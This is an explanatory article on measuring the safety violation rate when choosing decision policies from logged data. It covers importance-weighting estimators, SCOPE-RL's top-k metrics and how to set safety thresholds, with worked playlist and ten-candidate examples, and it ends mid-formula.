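# Safety violation rate in offline policy selection: how often policies chosen from logged data perform worse than the policy that produced the data

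## How are new policies judged and chosen from logged data?

Off-policy selection uses records of past decisions to choose which new decision rules to put into use. Hospitals, schools and online services hold such records, and they often have good reason not to try every new rule on patients, pupils or customers. However, a rule that looks good in the records may perform worse in use than the rule it replaces. The safety violation rate is the share of chosen rules whose true performance falls below a preset level, usually the performance of the old rule.

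Suppose a music service recommends playlists on its home screen. One program currently chooses which playlist each visitor sees, and the engineers want to know which of ten possible replacements would get people to listen more. Spotify faced nearly this problem in 2018. *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms* (Gruson, Chandar and colleagues, 2019) compared twelve recommendation algorithms, including the baseline, that chose mainly among about 200 playlists. Success meant that a user who saw a playlist streamed a track from it for at least 30 seconds.

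### Policies, values and logs

Each of the eleven programs in the example is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a|s). The situation s might include the visitor's listening history and the time of day. The action a is the playlist on display, and the reward r is 1 if the visitor streams it and 0 otherwise. The program now running is the behaviour policy, π_b, and the ten replacements are candidate policies. For each visit, the logged data contain the situation, the action and the reward. A careful operator also stores the action's probability under the behaviour policy, because most of the methods below need it.

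The policy value J(π) is the reward to expect from deploying π. For one-step decisions like these,

J(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a|s) q(s,a) ],

where q(s,a) is the expected reward of action a in situation s, and E averages over the situations that visitors bring. Here J(π) is simply the fraction of visits that end in a stream.

Many decisions come in sequences, and an early action can change what happens later. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (2020) covers a six-week test of four ways to shuffle the tracks within a playlist, one of which favoured tracks that sounded like the one the user had just heard. Under that policy the first choice shapes the second. A log of such decisions holds whole sequences of T steps, and the value adds up the rewards along the way:

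J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ], for t = 0, …, T − 1.

Here E is the average over sequences that would occur under π. The discount factor γ (0 < γ ≤ 1) gives later rewards less weight, unless γ = 1, when all steps count equally. Setting T = 1 gives the one-step case.

### Reweighting the log

The average reward in the log is a fair estimate of the behaviour policy's value, J(π_b), but not of a candidate policy's value, because the log holds rewards only for actions that the behaviour policy took. *On the Value of Bandit Feedback* (2019) describes this situation as bandit feedback.

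If the running program showed a visitor a jazz playlist, nobody knows whether that visitor would have streamed the folk playlist that a candidate policy would show instead.

Importance weighting repairs the mismatch by counting each logged entry more or less heavily, according to how much more or less often the candidate would take the logged action. The importance weight is w = π(a|s) / π_b(a|s). Suppose there are only two playlists, A and B. The behaviour policy shows B with probability 0.1, and the candidate would show it with probability 0.9. Each logged showing of B then counts nine times, and each showing of A counts one ninth. A log of 1,000 visits might look like this:

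| Playlist | Times shown | Streams | Weight | Streams × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 270 | 1/9 | 30 |
| B | 100 | 50 | 9 | 450 |

The weighted streams add up to 480, so the estimate for the candidate is 480/1,000 = 0.48, compared with 0.32 for the behaviour policy. If the true streaming rates are 30% for A and 50% for B, the estimate is exactly right, since 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.48.

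Weighting also makes the estimate noisy, because nearly all of it depends on the hundred showings of B. If 60 of those visitors had streamed the playlist by luck, the candidate's estimate would have jumped to 0.57, while the behaviour policy's average would have risen only from 0.32 to 0.33. Real weights can be much larger. Gruson and colleagues describe a playlist that the behaviour policy shows with probability 0.001 and a candidate with probability 0.5, so that one stream counts 500 times. They therefore also tried capping the weights, which reduces the noise but introduces some bias.

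Reweighting cannot account for actions that the behaviour policy never takes. It needs π_b(a|s) > 0 wherever π(a|s) > 0, a condition that Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, call common support. Operators often leave some randomness in a running system for this reason. Spotify went further and completely shuffled recommendations for a small group of users, but this worsens the users' experience, and Gruson and colleagues had only 6,285 such sessions.

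### The main estimators

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) is estimating a candidate policy's value from data that another policy produced. *SCOPE-RL* (Kiyohara, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023), a software library for OPE, implements all the estimators below. In the formulas, mean[…] is the average over the logged sequences, sums run over the steps of a sequence, and a hat marks an estimate.

**Direct method.** Analysts fit a model Q̂(s,a) to the log. It predicts the total reward to come after action a in situation s if the candidate makes every later decision. Averaging over the candidate's own choices gives V̂(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q̂(s,a), and the estimate is

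Ĵ = mean[ V̂(s₀) ].

The result varies little from one log to the next, but a wrong model biases it. Jiang and Li (2016) add in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the size of this bias is generally hard to work out from the data.

**Importance sampling.** In a sequence the one-step weights multiply. Write Wₜ = w₀ × w₁ × … × wₜ for the product up to step t. The simplest version multiplies all the rewards in a sequence by the weight of the full sequence. Per-decision importance sampling uses only the weights up to each reward, since later actions cannot affect earlier rewards:

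Ĵ = mean[ Σₜ γᵗ Wₜ rₜ ].

This estimate is unbiased under common support, provided the analysts did not build the candidate from the same logs, but its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives an example with one situation and two actions. The behaviour policy picks each action with equal probability, and the candidate always picks the same one. With 20 steps, about one logged sequence in a million matches the candidate's choices at every step. That sequence gets a final weight of 2²⁰, roughly a million, and every other sequence gets zero.

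**Doubly robust estimation.** Here the model supplies a first guess, and importance weighting corrects only the model's errors:

Ĵ = mean[ Σₜ γᵗ ( Wₜ (rₜ − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ)) + Wₜ₋₁ V̂(sₜ) ) ], with W₋₁ = 1.

Suppose a model of the two playlists correctly estimates A at 0.30 but underestimates B at 0.45. The direct method then gives 0.435. The log contains five more streams of B than the model predicts, and each counts nine times, so the correction is 45/1,000, which brings the estimate back to 0.48. The estimator is unbiased if the conditions for importance sampling hold and, as Jiang and Li spell out, analysts fit the model on data other than the sequences they average over, for example by splitting the log in two. A good model lowers the variance, but the estimate can still be very noisy when sequences are long or the set of actions is large.

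**Marginalised importance sampling.** This family drops the product of weights. It compares how often the two policies reach a given situation and take a given action there, using the ratio ρ(s,a) = d(s,a) / d_b(s,a), where d is that frequency under the candidate and d_b under the behaviour policy:

Ĵ = mean[ Σₜ γᵗ ρ(sₜ,aₜ) rₜ ].

In Jiang and Xie's example, the ratio for the candidate's action is 2 at every step, however long the sequence, so the variance problem is smaller. But analysts have to estimate ρ from the log, and errors in the estimate bias the result.

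**Self-normalised variants.** Any of the weighted estimators can divide its weights by their average in the log. For per-decision importance sampling this gives

Ĵ = mean[ Σₜ γᵗ (Wₜ / mean[Wₜ]) rₜ ].

If playlist B appears in 110 of the 1,000 visits, with the same streaming rates as before, the plain estimate rises to 0.525, while the self-normalised one stays near the truth at 0.482. Self-normalising makes the estimate more stable but adds a bias that shrinks as the log grows. In the Spotify comparison, Gruson and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how closely each estimated ranking matched the live one. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for random ones. A weighted estimate with a very high cap and no normalisation scored 0.424, and a normalised one with a cap of 100,000 scored 0.636.

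No family of estimators is best on every task. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2023) compared estimators on seven simulated control tasks. The estimator with the best balance of risk and return changed from task to task, and doubly robust methods did not consistently beat the simpler ones.

### From the log to a live test

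Because the estimates can be this far off, organisations seldom choose a policy from them alone. Analysts usually compute Ĵ for every candidate first and keep the k policies with the highest estimates, called the top-k set. They then run those policies in an A/B test, a live trial that assigns users to policies at random, and the winner becomes the new production policy. With ten candidates and k = 3, seven are never tested on users.

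Teams screen new policies on logged data first because A/B tests are expensive and slow. Gruson and colleagues report that Spotify tested about 200 ideas a week offline and five a week in A/B tests. An A/B test typically lasts weeks, according to *Recommender Systems* (2023).

A live test can also pick the worse algorithm. Konishi and colleagues simulated the choice between two fairly similar algorithms 10,000 times. Comparing the average rewards of the two test groups picked the worse algorithm in 27.49% of trials, while importance weighting on one algorithm's log did so in only 9.05%. Both offline estimates came from the same log, so their errors tended to be in the same direction and partly cancelled in the comparison. This advantage can vanish when the two algorithms differ a lot, because the weights then become extreme.

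A bad policy in the top-k set harms people during the test even if the test correctly rejects it. Spotify assigned about 1% of users to each policy in its playlist test. On a service with ten million users, that would be 100,000 people per policy. If a candidate's true value is 0.20 streams per visit and the running policy's is 0.32, the candidate yields 12,000 fewer streams per 100,000 visits. When the actions are medical treatments, a bad policy gives patients worse care during the test.

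How often live tests expose users to something worse depends on which changes are tested. All eleven alternatives in Spotify's 2018 playlist test beat the baseline, by 17% to 56%. According to Spotify's *What is a Product Experimentation?*, the company runs more than 10,000 experiments a year on product changes of every kind and rolls back 42% of them after a regression in guardrail metrics, which track possible harm. The 42% covers much more than recommendation policies, and a drop in one guardrail metric doesn't necessarily mean a lower policy value.

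### Three measures of accuracy

To compare OPE estimators, researchers need the true values J(π), which they can get by running every candidate in a simulator. The safety violation rate counts how many bad policies reach the live test, which the three usual accuracy measures leave out. Below, m is the number of candidates.

- Mean squared error is the squared gap between estimated and true value, averaged over the candidates and over repeated logs: MSE = (1/m) Σ E[ (Ĵ(π) − J(π))² ].
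- Rank correlation compares each candidate's true rank R(π) with its estimated rank R̂(π), and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse: RankCorr = 1 − 6 Σ (R(π) − R̂(π))² / (m(m² − 1)).
- Regret@k is the value lost when the best candidate misses the top-k set, and it is zero whenever that candidate gets in, however bad the other k − 1 are: Regret@k = (highest J(π) among all candidates) − (highest J(π) in the top-k set).

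## How is the safety violation rate defined and measured?

In the SCOPE-RL paper, Kiyohara and colleagues define the safety violation rate@k as

rate@k = (1/k) Σ 1{ J(π) < J̄ },

where J̄ is the safety threshold, the lowest policy value that the operator will accept. The sum runs over the top-k set, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if it does not. The estimates Ĵ(π) determine which policies enter the sum. After that only the true values J(π) matter, so a policy with a badly inflated estimate is no violation as long as its true value reaches the threshold. The inequality is strict, and a policy exactly at J̄ passes. If J̄ is the behaviour policy's own value, keeping the behaviour policy never counts as a violation.

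### An example with ten candidates

This example has ten candidates, named A to J from highest to lowest true value, and a threshold of J̄ = 10. A to D meet the threshold and the other six do not. The table lists the candidates from highest to lowest estimated value, which is the order they enter the top-k set as k grows.

| k | Policy added | Estimate | True value | Rate@k | Rate@k with a perfect ranking |
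|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 13 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | G | 12.5 | 8 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 12 | 13 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | E | 11.5 | 9.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | C | 10.8 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 6 | D | 9.8 | 11 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 7 | F | 9.2 | 9 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 8 | H | 7 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | I | 6.5 | 6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 | J | 5 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An operator who can test four policies live would run A, G, B and E. G and E are below the threshold, so the rate@4 is 0.5. Regret@4 is zero because the set includes A, the best candidate. If the operator lowered the threshold to 9, E would be acceptable and the rate@4 would drop to 0.25.

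The rate also depends on the pool of candidates. Six of the ten are bad, so picking policies at random gives a rate of 0.6 on average for any k. At k = 10 every estimator scores exactly 0.6, because the top-k set is the whole pool. Only four candidates are good, so even a perfect ranking produces violations from k = 5 onwards. The estimator in the example does as well as a perfect ranking from k = 6, where D, the last of the good policies, enters the top-k set, so its mistakes affect the rate only at smaller k. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without k, J̄ and the share of bad policies in the pool.

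Two estimators can have the same mean squared error, rank correlation and regret but different violation rates. SCOPE-RL's *Risk-Return Assessments of OPE via SharpeRatio@k* illustrates this with one estimator that underestimates near-optimal policies and another that overestimates poor ones. The same thing happens with the ten candidates if estimator X is wrong only about B, which it values at 9.2 instead of 13, and estimator Y is wrong only about E, which it values at 13.3 instead of 9.5. Each error is 3.8, so both estimators have a mean squared error of 1.44. Both also have a rank correlation of 0.93 and a regret@3 of zero. But X's top three are A, C and D, which are all good. Y's top three are A, E and B, which gives it a rate@3 of 0.33.

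A benchmark on MountainCar, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, gave a similar result. Mean squared error and regret both favoured marginalised importance sampling, but according to SCOPE-RL, neither measure reflected the risk of deploying a nearly worst-case policy within that estimator's first four picks.

### Setting the threshold in SCOPE-RL

SCOPE-RL computes the rate only on request. SCOPE-RL's *scope_rl.ope.ops*, the reference page for the selection module, lists a switch called return_safety_violation_rate, which is off by default. Two parameters set J̄:

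- safety_threshold takes an absolute value, such as 10.
- relative_safety_criteria takes a multiple of the behaviour policy's value. A setting of 0.9 requires a candidate to reach 90% of that value, and 1.0, the setting in the SCOPE-RL paper's examples, requires all of it. The parameter works only when a single behaviour policy produced the log.

The output contains a separate rate for each k up to a chosen maximum and for each logged dataset.

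Setting one of the two threshold parameters explicitly is safer than relying on the defaults. The reference page lists both defaults as None, and its worked example for the function that computes error rates sets neither, yet the output includes a safety threshold of 13.284. That is exactly 90% of 14.76, the behaviour policy's value as calculated from the other numbers in the output. A user who wants "no worse than the current policy" but leaves both parameters unset therefore apparently gets a looser test, which a policy 9% worse than the current one would pass.

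The same calculation works for quantities other than the policy value. An example in SCOPE-RL's documentation applies an absolute threshold of 9.0 to what the software calls the 10% lower quartile, the return that a policy falls below in only the worst tenth of sequences. Requiring this return to be at least 9 is usually much stricter than requiring an average of 9.

### Accepting and rejecting candidates

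A top-k set always has k members, however low their estimates are. With k = 8, the operator in the example would test H, even though its estimate of 7 is already far below the threshold. The alternative is to accept every candidate whose estimate reaches J̄ and reject the rest. With J̄ = 10 that means accepting A, G, B, E and C. The result can be scored in several ways:

- 2 of the 6 bad policies get accepted (G and E).
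- 1 of the 4 good policies gets rejected (D).
- 2 of the 5 accepted policies are bad.

SCOPE-RL's two error rates are the share of bad policies that are accepted and the share of good policies that are rejected. The violation rate corresponds instead to the share of accepted policies that are bad. Here that share equals the rate@5 because the accepted policies happen to be the top five.

When most candidates are bad, the share of bad policies that an estimator accepts can differ greatly from the share of accepted policies that are bad. If a pool has 60 bad policies and 4 good ones, an estimator with the same error rates as before accepts a third of the bad policies (20) and three quarters of the good ones (3). Of the 23 accepted policies, 87% are bad, compared with 40% for the original pool. An error rate that looks tolerable for a few carefully designed candidates can therefore be far too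 high for a large batch of automatically generated ones.

The literature has no consistent names for the two errors. In the SCOPE-RL paper's formulas, accepting a bad policy is a Type I error and rejecting a good one is a Type II error. The software's reference page reverses the labels, so failing to detect an unsafe policy is a Type II error.

A later paper, *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025), uses the terms Type I and Type II error inconsistently. It tests the null hypothesis that a new policy is only as good as the old one against the alternative that it is better. Under the usual statistical convention, accepting a policy that is no better would be a Type I error. But the appendix reports a Type II error rate of 1.000 for the direct method and explains that the method could not detect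 any unsafe policy, so Type II must mean accepting a bad one. A sentence on the doubly robust estimator then cites high Type I error rates as the reason almost half of the unsafe policies were accepted, although the matching figure, 0.468, is in the Type II column. Anyone comparing error rates across these sources should check what each one counts and what it divides by, and disregard the label.

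### Other quantities called a violation rate

The SCOPE-RL paper calls the rate@k a "probability", but the formula gives a proportion for one top-k set chosen from one log. Other researchers use nearly the same name for how often a selection method goes wrong over many logs. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) studies decision problems that change over time and counts how often a method deploys a policy that will perform worse than an existing safe one. The paper's own method either returns one new policy or keeps the safe policy, so there is no top-k set.

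The average rate@k and the share of logs with at least one bad pick can differ a good deal. For example, if two selection methods are each run on 100 different logs with k = 4, the first might pick exactly one bad policy on every log, while the second picks four bad policies on 25 logs and none on the other 75. The average rate@4 is 0.25 for both, but the first method picks at least one bad policy on every log and the second does so on only a quarter of them. Which of these numbers a paper reports matters to an operator who will run all four policies on patients.

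Methods with a safety guarantee usually limit how often violations occur across logs. The user sets the highest violation probability they will tolerate, δ, and the method should stay below it. *CSPI-MT* (2024) presents a method that adopts a new policy only if it appears better than the baseline with a preset probability, and reports that the method controls the rate of adopting worse policies in adversarial settings. The experiments in *SNPL* (2025), which deals with several objectives at once, also check that the method keeps its safety errors at the desired level.

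Chandak and colleagues also use "safety-violation rate" in their algorithm listings for this tolerated level, α, which they set before running the algorithm. In their simulated recommender system, they set it at 5%. The measured frequency of violations was between 0% and 6.6% for their main method, depending on how fast users' tastes changed, and between 9.4% and 40.2% for a version without the safety test.

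An analyst can also estimate the probability that one particular policy is a violation. If the analyst gives a policy a 20% chance of being worse than the current one, the 20% expresses the analyst's uncertainty after seeing a single log. The policy's true value doesn't depend on the log. Policy E, for example, has a true value of 9.5, so against a threshold of 10 it is a violation whichever log is drawn. The analyst's probability is probably what a hospital most wants to know about the policy it is about to adopt. A frequency over logs measures how reliable the selection method is in general, but the method may be less reliable than usual on the hospital's own log.

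### Where the true values come from

The true values of the candidate policies usually come from running them in a simulator and averaging the returns. SCOPE-RL's *Example Codes for Off-Policy Selection* notes that checks against true values work only when the input data include these averages. With an old hospital log and no simulator, nobody can compute the rate.

A live test also provides the values, but only for the policies tested. That is enough to compute the rate@k, which depends only on the top-k set. Regret@k and the accept/reject error rates require the values of all candidates, including those the operator screened out.

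Even in a simulator, the "true" values are averages over a finite number of sequences. The examples in SCOPE-RL's documentation use 100 per candidate. If single returns have a standard deviation of 5, an average of 100 has a standard error of 0.5. Policy E, whose true value is 9.5, would then appear to reach the threshold of 10 about 16% of the time, and D, at 11, would appear to miss it about 2% of the time. If the operator also estimates J̄ from 100 logged sequences, that 16% rises to about 24%. Simulating more sequences is an easy way to reduce this error. With 10,000 per candidate, the standard error is 0.05, and only policies very close to the threshold are likely to be misclassified.

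Noise distorts the measured violation rate more when the method under study often keeps the old policy. Chandak and colleagues met this problem in a simulation of diabetes treatment, in which a policy sets a virtual patient's insulin doses over a day. They could observe the returns of single days but did not know the exact value of any policy. Comparing the average returns of the chosen and old policies in each run would produce false violations. In runs where the method kept the old policy, both averages come from the same policy, and chance alone puts the chosen one lower about half the time. If 70 of 100 runs kept the old policy, this comparison would add about 35 false violations.

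Their correction splits the probability of a violation into two factors:

P(violation) = P(new policy deployed) × P(new policy is worse, given that it was deployed).

Runs that keep the safe policy don't add to the violation rate, because a policy cannot be worse than itself. For each simulated day, the researchers average the returns of all the runs that deployed a new policy. If this average is lower than the safe policy's average return, the estimated violation rate for that day is the fraction of runs that deployed a new policy. If it is higher, the estimate is zero. For example, if 30 of 100 runs deployed a new policy and their average return was lower, the estimate is 0.30.

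This removes the false violations, but it compares the 30 runs as a group, so it misses ten harmful policies if the other twenty do well enough. A few disastrous policies can also lower the average enough that all 30 count as violations. Where a simulator allows it, estimating each deployed policy's value separately from many sequences is the better check.

### How many runs are enough

A single log gives a single rate@4, which can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. To learn how a selection method performs in general, researchers draw new logs and repeat the whole procedure, including training the candidates if they come from the same data. The number of repetitions is often small. For example, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues report violations out of 30 runs per setting, and several results are 0 out of 30.

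Zero violations in 30 runs is weaker evidence than it looks. If a method returns a bad policy with probability p, it gets through n independent runs without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a method has no violations in 30 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate is 9.5%. A method with a true rate of 9.5% would still show no violations in about one of every twenty such experiments. The limit rises to about 15% with one violation in 30 runs, and to 26% with no violations in only ten runs. A result of 0 out of 30 therefore cannot confirm that a method meets a tolerated level of δ = 5%. Confirming that level requires at least 59 runs without a violation, and confirming a level of 1% requires 299.

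Combining runs from different settings tightens the upper limit on the average violation rate, but not the limit for each setting. One method in the 2025 paper by Kiyohara and colleagues had no violations in 30 runs with each of seven behaviour policies. Across all 210 runs, the limit on the average rate is 1.4%. If the risk were concentrated in one setting, the limit for that setting would still be 9.5%. An operator has only one behaviour policy, and it may resemble the one in the risky setting.

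Researchers also cannot increase the number of trials by counting each policy in a top-k set separately. Thirty logs with four selected policies each yield 120 policies, but the four in each set were selected using the same log. If that log contains a lucky run of rewards for one action, every candidate that favours the action gets an inflated estimate, and several bad policies can enter the set together. The safe method is to record one number for each log, either the rate@k or whether the set contained any bad policy, and calculate the uncertainty from those 30 numbers.

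### How bad the violations are

The rate counts violations without regard to their size. E misses the threshold of 10 by half a point and J misses it by six, and each counts once. Kiyohara and colleagues therefore report two further measures for the same top-k set in the SCOPE-RL paper:

- worst@k is the lowest true value in the set.
- mean@k is the average true value in the set.

Neither uses a threshold, and higher is better for both. The next table shows all three measures for four possible top-4 sets from the example.

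| Top-4 set | Rate@4 | worst@4 | mean@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, G | 0.25 | 8 | 11.75 |
| A, B, E, G | 0.50 | 8 | 11.13 |
| A, B, C, J | 0.25 | 4 | 10.75 |
| A, B, E, J | 0.50 | 4 | 10.13 |

The set A, B, C, J has fewer violations than A, B, E, G, but its worst policy is much worse and its average is lower. Most operators would probably rather test A, B, E, G. Smaller reversals also occur in experiments. In one of the movie-recommendation settings in the 2025 paper, where the threshold was 95% of the behaviour policy's value, one method had a single violation in 30 runs and another had three. But the first method's lowest value was slightly worse, at 93.1% of the behaviour policy's value compared with 93.6% for the second.

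Worst@k shows immediately whether there is any violation, since the rate is zero exactly when worst@k reaches J̄. It cannot show how many there are. Mean@k can hide violations completely: all four sets in the table have a mean above 10. On the other hand, the mean has a natural meaning in a live test. If the operator splits users evenly among A, B, E and G, the average user gets 11.13, which is more than the 10 that a behaviour policy exactly at the threshold would have given them. The test as a whole then does more good than harm, although half of its users get something worse than before. Whether that is acceptable depends on the application, and a music service can answer differently from a hospital. (SCOPE-RL also offers a combined score, SharpeRatio@k, which divides the best policy's gain over the behaviour policy by the spread of values in the set.)

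None of the three measures accounts for how many people are exposed to each policy. Suppose the operator tests G on 10,000 users and E on 100,000. G falls short of the threshold by 2 points per user, a total of 20,000. E falls short by only 0.5 points per user, but its total is 50,000. An operator who cares about overall harm and knows the size of each test group can add up these totals. The length of the test also matters, because a bad policy that the operator stops after a day does less damage than one that runs for six weeks.

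The policy value is an average over users, so a policy can count as safe even if it harms some of them. If a new policy raises the outcome by one point for 90% of users and lowers it by five points for the other 10%, its value rises by 0.4 and it counts as safe. The average can also hide rare disasters. Kiyohara and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where a catastrophic accident is unacceptable even if its probability is below 0.1%. For such cases, SCOPE-RL can estimate the whole distribution of returns and compute the top-k measures on the worst part of it instead of the mean.

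## What should the safety threshold be?

The usual threshold is the value of the behaviour policy, J̄ = J(π_b). In their 2025 paper on recommender systems, Kiyohara and colleagues call it a reasonable choice because it rules out policies that do worse than the existing one. The operator can always meet it by keeping the behaviour policy. It is also easy to estimate, because the average reward in the log needs no importance weights. In the log of 1,000 visits with two playlists, the behaviour policy's average of 0.32 has a standard error of about 0.015, while the candidate's weighted estimate of 0.48 has a standard error of about 0.062.

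All this assumes that the logging policy is also the one in normal use. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, point out that companies often run a separate logging policy, which adds randomness to the production policy and is rarely very competitive. Spotify's fully shuffled sessions are an extreme case. Their average reward would be a very low threshold, and a candidate could pass it while doing much worse than the recommendations most users get. When the two policies differ, the threshold should be the production policy's value, which analysts have to estimate with importance weights, as they would for a candidate.

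### Fractions, allowed losses and outside requirements

An operator can also set the threshold below the behaviour policy's value, or ignore that value altogether.

| Threshold | Formula | Example with J(π_b) = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy's value | J̄ = J(π_b) | 10 |
| Fraction of it | J̄ = c × J(π_b) | 9.5 with c = 0.95 |
| Allowed loss | J̄ = J(π_b) − ζ | 9 with ζ = 1 |
| Outside requirement | J̄ = a fixed number | 12 |

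One reason to accept a small loss is that new items need some exposure before anyone can learn whether users like them. There is also a statistical reason, which is that if a candidate is exactly as good as the behaviour policy, no amount of data will reliably show that it is at least as good, but enough data will show that it is at most 5% worse.

A threshold set as a fraction of the behaviour policy's value, such as the 95% of average logged reward that Kiyohara and colleagues used in their 2025 experiments, only makes sense if rewards have a natural zero. If the rewards are costs and the behaviour policy's value is −100, the threshold is −95, which the behaviour policy itself would fail. Losses can also compound. If each new policy becomes the baseline for the next and each is 5% worse, the tenth replacement has only 60% of the original value, even though every one passed. Adding a fixed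 minimum value prevents this.

An allowed loss ζ (zeta) is common in research on safe policy improvement, which looks for algorithms that rarely make a policy worse. The guarantee, as Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) state it in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, is

P( J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ) > 1 − δ.

Ideally, the operator would choose ζ according to what users can tolerate. Engelen and colleagues note that in practice, researchers often first choose how many log entries an action needs in a given situation before the algorithm may change how often it takes that action, and then compute ζ from that number.

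The guarantee can be useless. In a small problem with ten situations, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, all policy values lie between −10 and 10, so no policy can be worse than another by more than 20. With a minimum of 1,000 entries for each action in each situation and δ = 0.05, the best bound that Engelen and colleagues cite gives a ζ of about 48 minus the estimated gain of the new policy. That gain cannot exceed 20, so ζ is at least 28 and the guarantee rules out nothing. Reducing the 48 to 1 would take about 2.4 million entries for each action in each situation. Comparing ζ with the range of possible values shows whether a guarantee has this problem.

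The safety threshold might be an outside requirement from a regulator, a contract or a clinical guideline. Its advantage is that it doesn't drop when the behaviour policy performs badly. But the behaviour policy may itself miss the requirement, and then keeping that policy is no longer a safe fallback.

### Strong and weak baselines

The same candidates can look safe or dangerous depending on the safety threshold. The next table uses the ten candidates A to J again, with the same estimates and the same top-4 set (A, G, B and E). Only the threshold changes.

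| Threshold | Bad policies in the pool | Rate@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (weak behaviour policy) | 1 of 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.50 |
| 13.5 (near-optimal behaviour policy) | 9 of 10 | 0.75 |

A rate of zero against the weak baseline is little evidence of the estimator's quality, since choosing four policies at random would give an average rate of only 0.10. Against the near-optimal baseline, even a perfect ranking gives a rate of 0.75, because A is the only candidate that performs at least as well as the baseline.

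The 2025 experiments by Kiyohara and colleagues partly fit the pattern that a weak baseline makes the threshold easier to pass. On movie data, a learning method without a safety test often fell below the threshold when the behaviour policy was near-optimal. But a method that uses deliberately cautious value estimates often fell below it when the behaviour policy was random or worse than random. Some films were new and absent from the log, and the cautious method became overconfident about mediocre films that were in it.

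In a second experiment, which matched labels to documents, the method without a safety test reached on average 84% of a poor behaviour policy's value and 56% of a near-optimal one's. It missed the 95% threshold in all 30 runs with both policies, so the violation rate was 100% for each. Reporting the rate at several thresholds would have shown that the method fell further short with the near-optimal policy. It also helps to report how the behaviour policy compares with a simple reference, such as choosing actions at random.

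### The threshold is an estimate too

The operator never knows J(π_b) exactly, so a comparison with the threshold has two sources of error. Jeunen and Ustimenko recommend estimating the difference between the two values directly. Its variance is

Var( Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_b) ) = Var( Ĵ(π) ) + Var( Ĵ(π_b) ) − 2 Cov( Ĵ(π), Ĵ(π_b) ).

Analysts who put separate error bars on the estimated values of the candidate policy and the behaviour policy ignore the covariance between the two estimates. If both estimates come from the same log and the policies often choose the same actions, the covariance is positive and part of the error cancels in the difference, as in the simulation by Konishi and colleagues. For one-step decisions logged by the behaviour policy, the estimated difference is mean[ (w − 1) r ], where w is the importance weight and r is the reward. If the threshold is a fraction c of the behaviour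 policy's value, the 1 becomes c.

The gain depends on how similar the policies are. The next table reuses the two playlists, with 1,000 visits and a behaviour policy that shows B with probability 0.1. The third column treats the two estimates as independent.

| Candidate's probability of B | True gain | Standard error, separate estimates | Standard error, direct difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
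| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.064 | 0.058 |

The first candidate's true gain is smaller than the standard error of the separate comparison but almost three times the standard error of the direct comparison. The choice of method hardly matters for the second candidate.

Estimating the difference beats comparing two independent estimates whenever the covariance is positive. It is even more precise than the estimate of the candidate's value alone if

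2 Cov( Ĵ(π), Ĵ(π_b) ) > Var( Ĵ(π_b) ).

When each reward is 0 or 1 and the behaviour policy is the baseline, this condition reduces to J(π) > J(π_b)/2, so any candidate worth considering meets it. Jeunen and Ustimenko also simulated two policies whose values differed by only 0.005. Separate confidence intervals overlapped in every setting and so never revealed the difference, but direct estimates could.

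The covariance can be negative when a third policy produced the log. If the candidate and the production policy never choose the same action, a logged entry that raises one estimate adds nothing to the other, and the direct difference becomes noisier than the difference between two independent estimates. Subtracting a well-chosen constant from every reward reduces this noise. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) simulated tests of ranked lists. Without the correction, the variance of the direct difference rose above that of an ordinary A/B comparison as the rankings diverged, but it stayed below when a separate constant was used for each position in the list.

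The same idea helps when the operator compares the candidate with the production policy again in a live test. Jeunen argues that when both policies would choose the same action, the outcome adds noise but no information about which is better. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) uses this overlap only in the analysis. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (Gupta and Maji, 2026) also changes the test, so that users more often see the actions on which the policies disagree. In its simulations, the better of its two designs needed 39% to 51% of the traffic of a balanced A/B test for the same accuracy.

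### Logs from several policies

Many logs cover several versions of a system. The safety threshold should then be the current policy's value rather than the average over the whole log. Suppose an old policy produced 8,000 visits with a streaming rate of 0.30, and the current policy produced 2,000 visits with a rate of 0.36. The average over the whole log is 0.312, so a candidate with a true value of 0.33 would pass that threshold and still be worse than the current policy. The analyst can estimate the current policy's value from its own 2,000 visits.

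The older visits still help in estimating the candidates. *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (2020) defines a mixture of the logging policies,

π_*(a|s) = Σₖ ρₖ πₖ(a|s),

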